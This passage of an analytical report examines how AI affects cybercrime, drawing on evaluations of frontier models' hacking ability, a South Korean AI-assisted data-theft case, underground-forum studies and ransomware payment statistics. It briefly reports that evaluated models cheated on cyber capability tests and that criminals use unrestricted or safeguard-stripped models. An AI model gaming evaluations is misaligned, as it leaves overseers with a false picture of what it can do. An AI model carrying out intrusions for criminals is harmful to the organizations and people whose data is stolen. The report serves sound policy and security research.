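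Conti attracted professionals as well. A former member of a red team, which companies hire to attack their own systems as an exercise, broke into Conti's chat server to ask Stern for a job, and got one. Krebs on Security (2022) reported that Conti was also on good terms with several people at companies that helped victims pay ransoms. Cases like these are too few to show how often security professionals turn to crime, and those who work within reach of the police are the most likely to end up in court. But the cases show that criminals can get expert help from people with lawful jobs as well as from the unemployed.

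### Fewer jobs for junior programmers

AI might increase the number of people who have some technical training but no lawful job that uses it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records to track employment in jobs that AI can partly do. By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had held up. AI may not account for the whole decline, because technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back.

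The study counted jobs, so it doesn't show that crime rose, and an American graduate who can't find work as a programmer usually has options other than crime. But research on job loss gives some grounds for concern. Britto and colleagues found that layoffs increased crime in Brazil, and Gould and colleagues argued that lasting changes in the job market should matter more than short ones. If AI has permanently eliminated entry-level programming jobs, people who trained for them have more reason to consider using their skills for crime than they would in an ordinary recession. The effect would probably be strongest in places like those Lusthaus studied, where good jobs were already rare and the police do little about attacks on foreigners.

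But the criminal job market may shrink too. Conti's testers spent their shifts checking, about every four hours, whether newly updated antivirus programs could detect the group's software. Work like that is at least as easy to automate as a junior developer's. A young programmer who loses a lawful job to AI could find that criminals have also stopped hiring beginners, and would then have to commit attacks alone, with AI in place of colleagues, or stay out of crime.

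## How much expert work does AI now do for criminals?

In tests, the best AI models can do work on their own that would take a cybersecurity expert a full working day. Criminals have begun using AI agents against real companies, and one experienced hacker in South Korea apparently became about 16 times faster with them. It is much harder to tell whether AI has increased cybercrime overall.

### Tests of models

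The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gives models self-contained tasks in which they must find a weakness in a system and exploit it. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of these tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then works out each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes 80 percent of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, describes how this horizon has grown for the best models, using an exponential curve:

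h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here h₀ is the time horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the number of months the horizon takes to double. In November 2025 AISI estimated that d was 8 months, which would multiply the horizon by 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, which would multiply the horizon by nearly six in a year.

Two models then beat the faster trend. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, could reliably do tasks that take experts 16 minutes. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take almost two years with a doubling every 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed all six of AISI's longest tasks every time it tried, and those tasks take experts eight hours or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of the six every time, and the sixth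 too once AISI lifted its limit on how much text a model could process.

Six tasks is a small sample, and AISI had timed experts on only a few of them. AISI's tests on "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks, are closer to a real attack. The model has to complete a long chain of steps, 32 in the range called The Last Ones. Mythos Preview took over that network in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed that range before.

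Real attacks are harder in some ways. According to AISI, the ranges start with the attacker already inside the network, and they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score doesn't always mean a model did the work as intended.

Still, taking control of a whole network was one of the best-paid technical jobs in the ransomware business. BlackCat let the three Americans who attacked companies with its software keep 80 percent of the ransom. Models can now do much of this job on small, undefended networks, and many real companies have such networks. In the British survey that Murphy and Stone cite, most businesses had no policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

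Criminals can't necessarily use the models that do best in these tests. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, so that they could secure their software before others had similar tools. But other companies soon had comparable models. On AISI's expert-level tasks, the average pass rate was 71.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview, and about 50 percent for the best earlier models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

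Open-weight models are only slightly further behind. In July 2026 AISI found that two Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the shorter gap held, a model as capable as Mythos Preview would become available for anyone to download at some point between August and November 2026. However, AISI warned that its result could not show whether open-weight models would match the latest jump in closed models' capabilities.

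### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) to see whether Anthropic had exaggerated the model's cyber capabilities. The review distinguishes finding flaws in software from developing exploits, which means turning known flaws into working attacks.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Pesoli and colleagues argue that reliable attacks could stay expensive even as finding bugs gets cheaper, because turning a flaw into an attack takes so much more work. The index results weaken that argument, since most of the benchmarks test exploit development.

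The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI found that serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organizations exceeded the 2025 level by 142 percent in April 2026 and by 262 percent in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, had already used several other AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, a minor one, and raised four false alarms.

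Exploit development is probably the more useful of the two skills for most criminals. When a company fixes a flaw, it usually tells the public, and many of its customers take weeks or months to install the fix. A criminal who can quickly turn a published flaw into an attack doesn't need to find new flaws.

### Does AI help beginners?

These tests measure what a model can do when experts set it up and give it a clear goal, not how much a novice can do with it. The best way to find that out would be a randomized trial that gave some novices a capable model, gave others only a search engine, and set both groups the same tasks on a practice network.

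AISI's research on fraud comes closer to ordinary criminals' needs, but it tested models rather than people. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) measured how much models helped with complicated crimes, including romance scams and the impersonation of chief executives. The researchers ran about 20,000 evaluations on 14 models and found that the models offered little practical help, according to MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026). Open-weight models altered to remove their restrictions posed a higher risk.

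Fraud depends more on persuasion than on technical skill, so AI could help would-be hackers a great deal even if it does little for fraudsters. The study appeared in February 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it tested models that produce text, whereas an AI agent can also run the tools.

Asking people whether AI helps them is not a good substitute for a trial. Hughes and colleagues cite an experiment from early 2025 in which software developers expected AI tools to make them more productive but took 19 percent longer when using them. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging how much they benefit. Criminals could be just as wrong when they say that AI helps them or that it doesn't.

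### The South Korean data thefts

On October 26, 2026, police in Seoul said they had arrested seven people suspected of stealing 8.2 million personal and internal records from more than 90 organizations. These were the country's first arrests for large-scale hacking with generative AI, according to *'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미* (Park Gwang-ha, 2026).

The thefts had begun in September 2025. The victims included hospitals, universities, subsidiaries of large companies and 21 golf courses. Three insurance sellers lost a total of 3.22 million records, and 12 private academies lost 990,000, including some about children, as Ho Ying-chen reported in *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (2026).

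For about a year the alleged ringleader, a 32-year-old man, looked for vulnerable websites with a conventional scanning tool. At the end of August 2026 he began using an AI coding agent together with ARTEX, the Chinese program that someone also used against South Korean banks that autumn. Ho gives the dates, which make it possible to compare his pace before and after:

| | Before AI agents | With AI agents |
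|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2025 to August 30, 2026 | August 31 to October 13, 2026 |
| Length | about 364 days | 44 days |
| Organizations hacked | about 30 | 60 |
| Average per 30 days | 2.5 | 41 |

He became about 16 times faster, though the exact figure depends on the total, which police gave only as more than 90. If the total was 95, he became about 14 times faster.

AI may not account for the whole increase. Police said he also became less selective, so he may have started attacking easier targets. He may have been in a hurry, since police were already arresting his accomplices. Investigators also probably know more about the recent attacks, because AI agents tend to leave detailed records, and some of his earlier victims may never have been identified. But these effects would have to be very large to explain most of a 14-fold increase.

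#### The "no IT background" claim

Many reports presented the case as proof that anyone can now hack. Yoo (2026) is headlined *‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취* (roughly, "'Anyone can hack' becomes reality: non-specialist steals 8.2 million personal records with AI"). The ringleader did study arts and sports rather than computing, and told investigators he had learned to hack from YouTube videos and blogs.

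But he had also carried out mock attacks for a security company from 2019 to 2022, and he had hacked about 30 organizations before he adopted AI agents. AI made a trained attacker faster, which differs from skill substitution, where AI does work that the offender couldn't do at all.

Seoul police concluded from the case that AI was lowering the barrier to entry, and that one person with AI could now mount an attack that used to take a whole hacking group. This man is weak evidence for the first conclusion, but his 60 break-ins in 44 days support the second much better.

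The attacks on South Korean banks, by someone CrowdStrike considered relatively unskilled, are stronger evidence that AI can substitute for skill. Poor security also helped the attacker. Regulators found deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they reviewed, according to Park Han-sol (2026), in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*. Since no arrest has been reported, nobody can check the attacker's background. The Seoul case is a reason for caution, because headlines described a suspect with three years' experience at a security company as an amateur.

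#### Many break-ins, almost no money

The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports that the gang demanded a total of 360 million won ($272,000) from 38 organizations, an average of about $7,200 each. Park Gwang-ha reports that only one paid, and that it paid 300,000 won (about $230). Unless the gang also sold the data, its seven members earned roughly $2.50 in total for each organization they hacked.

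In Becker's rule, AI greatly reduced the cost of each attack (c) but did not increase the gain (Y). Stealing a golf club's customer list is evidently much easier than getting the club to pay for its return. The three Americans who used BlackCat's software got only one victim to pay, for about $1.2 million.

The police investigation was fairly conventional and began in June 2026, after one victim filed a complaint. Police arrested five accomplices between July and September, and in early October they caught a man in his twenties who had given orders over Telegram. They then identified the ringleader by analyzing records of the hacking, partly with their own AI system, and arrested him on October 15. His 60 fastest break-ins all took place after the investigation had begun, the last of them two days before his arrest. Either he didn't know how close the police were, or knowing didn't deter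 him.

Only 15 of the organizations had reported a crime by late October, and the initial charges cover only those 15 and about 900,000 records. The ringleader is in custody. Park Gwang-ha reports that police have also referred the other six suspects to prosecutors without detaining them, but The Korea Times says they still face questioning.

### What AI companies report about misuse

AI companies can sometimes observe criminals at work because the criminals type instructions into the companies' products. In August 2025, Anthropic published a collection of such cases. According to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming a core tool in cybercrime, Anthropic warns*, criminals used Anthropic's models at every stage, from choosing victims to extorting them, and had them carry out parts of the attack.

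Anthropic also described people with few technical skills who used AI to develop ransomware. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, says in a summary of the report that such work would once have taken years of training. That may be true of writing ransomware, but affiliates could already carry out attacks with a ransomware group's software without that training. AI might save them the developers' cut of the ransom rather than years of training.

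Google described a more automated attack in November 2026. A financially motivated hacker used AI agents to build and run an operation that stole thousands of logins in under six hours with almost no human involvement, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* (2026). This is further evidence that AI agents can do operational work for real criminals. It is harder to say how much the AI helped, because criminals have long used ordinary software to steal logins in bulk. We would need to know how long the same attack would have taken without AI and how many of the stolen logins were worth anything.

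These companies have better evidence than almost anyone else about what criminals ask AI to do, but they choose which cases to publish. A dramatic case makes a company's models look powerful and its investigators alert, and it may bring in customers if the company sells security products. Hughes and colleagues warn that firms have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend, and note that the underlying data usually stay private. A company also can't see crimes committed with a rival's model or with an open-weight model on a private machine. Because the cases are selected, its reports can show that a kind of attack is possible but not how common it is.

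### What criminals told each other

Hughes and colleagues tried to measure how common AI use was by studying a whole community instead of its most striking cases. They searched underground forums for AI-related words and kept 97,895 threads from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to December 10, 2025. Two researchers analyzed 3,203 of the threads in detail, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

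The researchers picked some threads at random and had an AI model select others that seemed to be about AI-assisted programming. The model's selection was full of long, detailed accounts of coding with AI, but such discussions were rare in the random samples. The researchers say the model's selection would have been completely misleading on its own. News reports and company case studies probably exaggerate in the same way, since they also pick out the most interesting examples.

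Before collecting their evidence, Hughes and colleagues described two possible futures:

- In the "Stand-Alone Complex", named after a Japanese science fiction series, AI agents largely automate the services that criminals now rent from each other. One person can buy a "crime gang in a box" and run it almost alone.
- In "Vibercrime", named after the practice of "vibe coding" (describing a program to an AI model and letting it write the code), AI helps more beginners get started and makes skilled people somewhat more productive. The market itself stays much the same.

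By the end of 2025 they had found even less change than the second scenario would involve. Forum members were excited about "dark AI", meaning chatbots that sellers advertised as having no restrictions on criminal use. But most of the discussion was speculation and requests for free access, and there was no significant evidence that novices had succeeded with these products. The apparent makers of one widely reported chatbot eventually admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

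Mainstream models saved experienced programmers some time, often in their lawful jobs. Beginners had more trouble because they couldn't tell which part of the code was wrong or explain the problem to the model. When one user shared a method for using AI to disguise malicious software, another replied that the work was so poor that defenders would be delighted to face it.

AI did catch on in businesses that were already highly automated and made little on each sale. Forum members used it to fill junk websites that earned advertising money, run fake social media accounts, write e-books and chat with the targets of romance scams. Some of these schemes brought in only a few hundred dollars a week. As more people joined, the income from each website or account tended to fall, and some scammers complained that they were losing victims to AI companions.

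On the forums they studied, Hughes and colleagues found almost no trade in AI agents for breaking into systems or running criminals' servers, and they infer that agents were not yet making much difference. Much of their argument rests on this lack of trade, because in the past, when a new method worked, forum members quickly began selling guides, tools and support for it. The inference is reasonable for the novices and small businesses that use these forums. As the researchers acknowledge, it is weaker for skilled groups, who may prefer to keep a profitable method to themselves, and for people who have moved from forums to Telegram or Discord.

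### How much has changed since 2025?

The forum data end four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and almost nine months before the Seoul ringleader adopted AI agents. Hughes and colleagues acknowledged that a major innovation might spread in 2026.

Their finding that criminals made little use of agents is out of date. Both the bank attacker and the Seoul ringleader used ARTEX, which does for break-ins roughly what the "crime gang in a box" was supposed to do for a whole criminal business. CrowdStrike's description of the bank attacker also suggests that at least one person with little skill got far more from AI than the novices on the forums did.

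Their view that technical skill matters less than administration and getting paid has held up much better. The Seoul gang, for example, had plenty of technical ability, which AI then multiplied, but it still couldn't make victims pay. The bank attacker had to ask an AI model where people usually sell stolen Korean data, which an established criminal wouldn't need to ask.

Forum research could also become less informative. Hughes and colleagues found that beginners valued a forum's company and shared identity as much as the knowledge they picked up there, so teenagers who want to belong to a group will probably keep joining. But someone who only wants money can ask a model the questions they would have asked on a forum, and researchers who study forums would never see that person. Forums could therefore look unchanged even if AI brings many solitary offenders into cybercrime.

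From mid-2025, forum members increasingly worried that AI was destroying programming jobs, and one freelance web developer complained that he could no longer find any clients. Hughes and colleagues suggest that AI's most important effect on cybercrime might turn out to be pushing skilled developers into crime.

### Counting flaws

If AI were helping large numbers of criminals, it might show up in security statistics. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice as many as in all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and it also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4 percent.

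Attackers exploited a steady share of flaws, but the total number of flaws was much larger in 2026. The same share would have meant fewer than 700 exploited flaws in 2025 and means about 1,400 in 2026, so on these figures the number roughly doubled. VulnCheck sells information about exploited flaws, so it knows the subject well but also benefits when companies worry about them.

The number of exploited flaws also doesn't measure the number of attacks, since attackers might use one flaw against a single company and another against 10,000. This may be why the experts in Martin's article had not seen exploitation rise to match the surge in new flaws. AI also helps defenders find and fix flaws, so a year with more recorded flaws could leave software safer if people install the fixes.

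The PHP scare of October 2026 shows that a serious flaw can cause less damage than people expect. An estimated 70 percent of websites use PHP, a programming language. On October 21 its developers issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had leaked early, and many people feared that criminals with AI would attack before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among the organizations that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

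By October 26 attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). So attackers knew how to use the flaws within five days. Fear of arrest is not the only possible explanation for the lack of reported mass attacks. Website owners had rushed to protect themselves, and some thefts may not have been discovered yet, since an intruder who quietly steals data can go unnoticed for months.

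### Why a rise would be hard to measure

Nobody knows how many cybercrimes took place before criminals had capable AI, which makes it difficult to say how many AI has added. The number that authorities hear about is

reported incidents = N × r

where N is the true number of incidents and r is the share that victims notice and report. Either can change. If publicity about AI persuaded victims to report 18 percent of incidents instead of 15 percent, reports would rise by a fifth without any increase in crime. In the Seoul case, r was about 17 percent. Someone who counted only the victims' own reports would find 15 thefts, while someone who used the police investigation would find more than 90.

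Even a real increase in reported cybercrime might have nothing to do with AI. Complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center grew by an average of about 14 percent a year from 2016 to 2025, and for most of that time AI was of little use to hackers. If novices caused a tenth of all reported incidents and AI doubled that number, total reports would rise by 10 percent. That is less than the average yearly increase, so the change would be almost impossible to spot.

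Researchers usually deal with this problem by finding a comparison group, as Di Tella and Schargrodsky did with the blocks in Buenos Aires that had no police guard. AI models became available almost everywhere at about the same time, so there is no obvious group of countries without them. Hughes and colleagues mention a study that compared reports of cryptocurrency scams and abusive internet addresses before and after the release of ChatGPT. Both increased, but without a comparison group it's impossible to tell how much of the increase would have happened anyway.

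Crimes in which offenders used AI are hard to count. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* notes that incident reports rarely identify the model involved. Victims usually can't tell whether the offender used AI. The Seoul police could separate the 60 AI-assisted break-ins from the earlier ones only after catching people and examining their records, so any count made this way would leave out the offenders who got away.

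Decoy servers avoid many of these problems because they record attacks whether or not anyone reports them. They worked well for measuring booter attacks, partly because researchers had been running them for years and knew the normal level of attacks. Decoys that imitate a poorly protected company could measure break-ins in the same way, but those set up now would have no baseline from before criminals had AI agents.

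## What limits ransomware now?

Ransomware is easier to study than most cybercrime because victims usually pay in bitcoin, and bitcoin transfers are public. In 2025 ransomware groups claimed about 50 percent more victims than in 2024, but the payments researchers could trace fell by about 8 percent. Attackers seem to have been limited by how few companies would pay, rather than by a shortage of companies to attack.

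### From break-in to payout

An attack starts with access to a company's network, which criminals often buy from a broker. According to *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026), an annual study by the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, the average price of access to one victim fell from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. Darkweb IQ, the security company that collected the prices, attributes the fall to automation, AI-assisted tools and a glut of stolen passwords. Brokers still charge much more for full control of a large company's network.

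The attacker then explores the network and copies valuable data. Some also encrypt the victim's files, while others only threaten to publish what they have stolen. Attackers copied data in 76 percent of the second-quarter 2026 cases in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), a quarterly report from Coveware, which helps victims deal with extortion.

The attackers then demand a ransom, and the victim or a hired negotiator usually tries to bargain it down. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) describes these later stages, using reports that American financial institutions must file with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency. Where the reports gave a method of communication, 67 percent of attackers used the anonymity network Tor and 28 percent used email. Some attackers take the agreed sum and then ask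 for more.

Victims made 97 percent of the reported payments in bitcoin. The attackers collect the money in digital wallets that no company controls, then launder it, often through cryptocurrency exchanges.

A ransomware group takes a percentage of its affiliates' ransoms, so it has good reason to prefer rich victims. Artem Stryzhak, an affiliate of the Nefilim group, gave one of its administrators 20 percent of his ransoms, according to the US Department of Justice. The administrators supplied the software and ran the website where the group published stolen data. They also encouraged Stryzhak to attack companies with more than $200 million in yearly revenue, the department said when he pleaded guilty.

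### How much victims pay

The main sources measure different things, so their figures can look contradictory.

| Source | What it measures | Total paid | Share who pay | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, 2025 | Payments to wallets linked to ransomware | $820 million | 28% | $59,556 |
| FinCEN, 2024 | Reports from American financial institutions | $734 million | – | $155,257 |
| Coveware, third quarter of 2026 | Its own cases | – | Just over 20% | $400,000 |
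| Sophos, 2026 | Survey of organizations that were attacked | – | 48% of those with encrypted data | – |

The SANS Institute explains that Chainalysis finds criminals' wallets through ransom notes, dark web posts and information from companies that respond to attacks. It keeps finding more wallets after it publishes a total. Its figure for 2024 rose from $813 million to $892 million, and The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* notes that Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to reach about $900 million. The 8 percent fall may therefore disappear. Even then, the average income per claimed victim would have dropped by about a third.

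The median payments differ even more than the totals. For 2024, Chainalysis's median is $12,738 and FinCEN's is about 12 times as much. Chainalysis can detect small payments that nobody reported to a bank, which probably explains much of the gap. Coveware's median is higher still because businesses that hire professional help are usually facing large demands. Coveware's median is also volatile and was $150,000 one quarter earlier.

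Estimates of how many victims pay differ less than they appear to. Sophos, a security company, found that attackers encrypted data in 56 percent of attacks and that 48 percent of victims whose data was encrypted paid. If nobody else paid, about 27 percent of all the organizations attacked did, which is close to Chainalysis's figure.

Refusals to pay have probably become more common, but less abruptly than Chainalysis's figures suggest. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's payment rates as 78.9 percent for 2022, 72.2 percent for 2023, a little over 60 percent for 2024 and about 28 percent for 2025. The sudden drop in 2025 is suspicious because that year's rate reflects a surge in claimed victims, and some groups padded their lists by reposting old victims or other groups' victims. Coveware's rate doesn't depend on criminals' claims, and it had also reached a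 record low, of 23 percent, by the third quarter of 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025*.

Growth in claimed attacks has also slowed, even though criminals had better AI than ever before. Ransomware groups claimed 4,641 victims in the first half of 2026, only 6 percent more than a year earlier, according to a count by the security company Bitdefender reported in Inside IT's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026).

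Some of the largest ransoms of 2026 went to attackers who relied on persuasion. The Silent Ransom Group stole files from law firms by posing as IT staff on the phone, and sometimes by walking into the office. Its victims paid enough to raise the average payment in Coveware's data to $1.9 million in the second quarter, before the average fell back to about $1 million in the third.

### The operation against LockBit

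The LockBit group accounted for 44 percent of ransomware incidents worldwide in 2022 (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025, *Ransomware 3.0*). In February 2024, British, American and other police forces took over its website and much of its infrastructure in Operation Cronos. According to Europol, they took down 34 servers, froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and arrested two people, in Poland and Ukraine. In May, American prosecutors charged Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, with running the group, but they could not arrest him in Russia.

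LockBit was back online within a week, but it did not regain its old position. By mid-2026 it had dropped out of Coveware's lists of the most common ransomware groups.

Many of LockBit's affiliates kept carrying out attacks. The security researchers at Cisco Talos think two other groups, Akira and Play, owed some of their success in 2025 to affiliates they had taken in from LockBit and other defunct groups. Other affiliates seem to have started working alone. The SANS Institute links the growing number of "lone wolf" attackers to the operations against LockBit and BlackCat, whose site American authorities had disrupted two months before the LockBit operation. Lone wolves carried out 17 percent of the attacks that Coveware handled in the second quarter of 2026, more than any group. In the third quarter no group had more than 6 percent, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak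 Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026).

The police also found that LockBit had kept data that victims had paid it to delete. Victims cannot check whether a criminal has deleted a file, so they have to rely on the criminal's promise. Many professional advisers had recommended paying because they assumed that LockBit would keep its promises to protect its reputation. The discovery may have done LockBit more lasting damage than the loss of its servers, which a group can replace.

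### Police, backups and refusing to pay

Ransomware income fell by about a third in 2024, the year of the LockBit operation. FinCEN recorded about $1.1 billion in payments in 2023 and $734 million in 2024. Chainalysis initially reported a similar drop of 35 percent, and TechTarget wrote that law enforcement had played a critical role. BlackCat and LockBit had together collected more than a quarter of the payments that FinCEN recorded from 2022 to 2024, so disrupting both could easily have had a large effect.

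But the number of incidents in FinCEN's data fell only slightly, from 1,512 to 1,476. The average amount per incident fell from roughly $730,000 to $500,000, while the median payment fell by only 11 percent. Most of the decline therefore came from the largest ransoms. The police may have broken up the groups that were best at extracting large sums, or large companies may have become better at recovering without paying. If fear of arrest had driven many attackers out of ransomware, we would expect a larger drop in incidents.

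FinCEN's figures can't rule out a fall in attacks, because they mostly cover cases in which someone paid or tried to pay. But ransomware groups claimed far more attacks on their own websites the following year. Ransomware income had also declined in 2022, before either police operation, so it can fall without one.

Improved defenses are the more likely cause of the long decline in payment rates, which began before police moved against LockBit. The incident response company Arete told Chainalysis that fewer victims were paying because they had better backups and tools that stopped attackers before they could finish. Backups help only against encryption, though, because attackers who have copied a company's data can still threaten to publish it.

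Victims of data theft without encryption have become especially unwilling to pay. Among Coveware's cases, only 15 percent of them paid in the second quarter of 2026. Paying seldom frees them from the legal duty to report a breach, and they have learned to expect criminals to break their promises. In June 2026, attackers stole many companies' customer records through the software firm Klue. Someone reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but a second criminal group turned out to have samples of it.

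It's hard to say how much of this distrust the police created, since the criminals also gave victims many reasons for it. Operation Cronos produced unusually good proof that paying doesn't guarantee the deletion of stolen data, so some victims probably refused to pay because of the police. Those refusals would reduce the expected gain from an attack (Y in Becker's rule), whatever attackers think of their chances of going to prison. The operation may therefore have reduced ransomware income substantially while deterring few attackers through fear.

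### Prison sentences in 2026

American courts imprisoned several ransomware criminals in 2026. One was Oleksii Lytvynenko, a Ukrainian who joined Conti in September 2021 and worked as both an intruder and a developer. He and others extorted about $634,000 from two victims in Tennessee, according to CyberScoop's *Conti ransomware crew member sentenced to four years in prison*. Police in Ireland found him in July 2023, asleep within reach of an open laptop running hacking software. Conti had disbanded the year before, but he kept attacking companies until the day of his arrest.

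A judge sentenced Lytvynenko to 48 months on September 10, 2026, five years after he joined the group. Four other alleged members have faced charges since 2023, but the US Department of Justice's *Conti Ransomware* case page lists no court hearings for them.

Artem Stryzhak was sentenced in October to 70 months in prison for his work with the Nefilim and Hive groups (Waqas, 2026, *Ukrainian Nefilim and Hive Affiliate Artem Stryzhak Jailed for 70 Months*). Spanish police had arrested him in 2024. The administrator who took 20 percent of his ransoms is still free, and the US government has offered up to $11 million for help finding him.

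Aleksei Volkov, a Russian who helped ransomware groups attack dozens of American organizations, was sentenced to 81 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into U.S. Companies*. His crimes caused more than $9 million in losses. The longest of these sentences was 16 years, for Maksim Silnikau, a Belarusian who created the Ransom Cartel group and attacked at least 18 companies, according to ThaiCERT's *Creator of Ransom Cartel Ransomware Sentenced to 16 Years in Prison* (2026). He had been active on Russian-language crime forums since at least 2005.

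These men will commit few cyberattacks from prison, but it is much less clear that their sentences deter others. Lytvynenko and Stryzhak were both living or traveling in western Europe when police caught them. An affiliate who stays in Russia, which generally doesn't extradite hackers, might conclude only that he should avoid traveling abroad. The punishment also came years after the crimes.

The loss of a single ransomware group can have little effect, as Conti's history shows. Conti took at least $150 million from more than 1,000 victims, according to the US Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Pleads Guilty to Wire Fraud Conspiracy*. After its chats leaked and it broke up in 2022, members regrouped under names including Black Basta, Royal and BlackSuit. Those three brands collected about $281 million between 2022 and 2024, by FinCEN's count, almost twice the total attributed to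 Conti.

### Payment bans

Governments could also try to cut ransomware income by forbidding victims to pay. North Carolina and Florida already forbid state agencies and local governments to pay. In July 2025 the British government announced plans to ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and to require other businesses to notify it before paying. American companies can generally pay, but sanctions make it illegal to pay certain groups.

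Public bodies are a sensible place to start a ban on ransom payments. In the Sophos survey, 72 percent of local and state government organizations paid, more than in any other sector. If attackers knew that a town council could not legally pay, they would have less reason to choose it over a private company. But some would attack private companies instead, and a ban can't deter attackers who don't check whom it covers.

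Refusing to pay can also be very expensive. The casino company MGM did not pay the criminals who attacked it in 2023 and estimated its damages at more than $100 million, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*. A hospital that can't treat patients faces a still harder choice. Under a ban on payments, today's victims would have to accept such harm so that there would be fewer victims later, and the ban would work only if most of them obeyed. Some would be tempted to pay in secret, which would also make the data on payments less reliable.

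### When is a small victim worth attacking?

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an attacker demands $10,000 and has a 25 percent chance of getting it. The expected return is $2,500. If the attack takes $5,000 worth of labor it loses money, but if AI cuts the labor to $500 it makes $2,000. Leaving legal risk aside, an attack pays when

q × D > c

where q is the chance of payment, D is the ransom and c is the cost of the attack.

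| Ransom | Expected return | Profit with $5,000 of labor | Profit with $500 of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $2,500 | −$2,500 | $2,000 |
| $100,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $24,500 |
| $1,000,000 | $250,000 | $245,000 | $249,500 |

Cheap labor lowers the smallest worthwhile ransom from $20,000 to $2,000, which makes many small businesses worth attacking. But it raises the profit on a million-dollar ransom by less than 2 percent. Criminals who can already extort large companies gain little from the savings on each attack, though they may gain a lot if AI lets them carry out more attacks.

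Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley used similar reasoning in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) to explain why most internet users escape harm despite careless security. Someone who uses their dog's name as a password is easy to rob if the thief knows the name. But a thief who wants to rob strangers would have to research the pets of a million people, and most of that effort would be wasted. An attack on a large population has to be profitable on average, so many possible attacks never happen even though some of the victims would be well worth robbing.

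AI could change this by making the wasted effort nearly free. An agent can research a million people, or try to break into thousands of small companies, without anyone being paid by the hour. If high labor costs were protecting small businesses, those businesses are losing that protection.

However, attackers compete for the same victims. In an earlier paper on phishing, *A Profitless Endeavor* (2008), Herley and Florêncio compared phishers to fishermen who overfish a shared sea. Easier phishing attracts more phishers, until the average phisher earns no more than he could elsewhere. Extortion may work the same way. Coveware reports that thieves often steal the same company's data more than once in a year, and that companies that have been through one extortion attempt see little point in dealing with the next. The 25 percent chance of payment could therefore fall as attacks become cheaper.

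In the earlier example, the risk of conviction added $1,500 to the cost of an attack, which is negligible for a million-dollar ransom. For the $10,000 ransom from a small victim, with cheap labor, it is three times the cost of the work and reduces the profit to $500. If the chance of payment then fell to 15 percent, the attack would no longer be worthwhile. So cheap labor might make the law matter more, at least for petty extortion, but this effect disappears if extra victims in a large campaign add almost no legal risk.

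### Are attackers moving to smaller victims?

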